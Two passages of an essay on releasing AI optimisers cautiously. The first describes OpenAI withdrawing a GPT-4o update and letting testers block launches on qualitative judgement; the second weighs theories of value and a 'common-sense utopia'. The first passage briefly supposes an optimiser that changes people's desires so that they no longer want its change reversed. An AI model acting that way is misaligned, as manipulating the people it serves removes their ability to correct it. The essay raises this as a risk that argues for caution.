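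OpenAI made changes of this sort after withdrawing its update. It committed to blocking launches based on testers' qualitative judgements, even when the measurements look good, and planned an optional trial phase in which users could give feedback before a release. Under such a policy, a tester who thinks a model seems wrong can stop it without first defining the problem. The policy works only if the company can still withdraw what it has released, which took OpenAI about 24 hours with GPT-4o. If an optimiser had already changed people's desires, they might see no reason to reverse the change.

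How much we would lose by being cautious depends on which theory of value is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live free and wonderfully happy lives, mostly without suffering, poverty or war. If value grows in proportion to resources, a civilisation that stopped there, with billions of galaxies unused, would have achieved almost none of the value it could have. Someone who thinks there is a limit to how much good we can add might consider this utopia close to the best we could do. She would have little to gain from an optimiser, and a great deal to lose if its definition of enjoyment were wrong.
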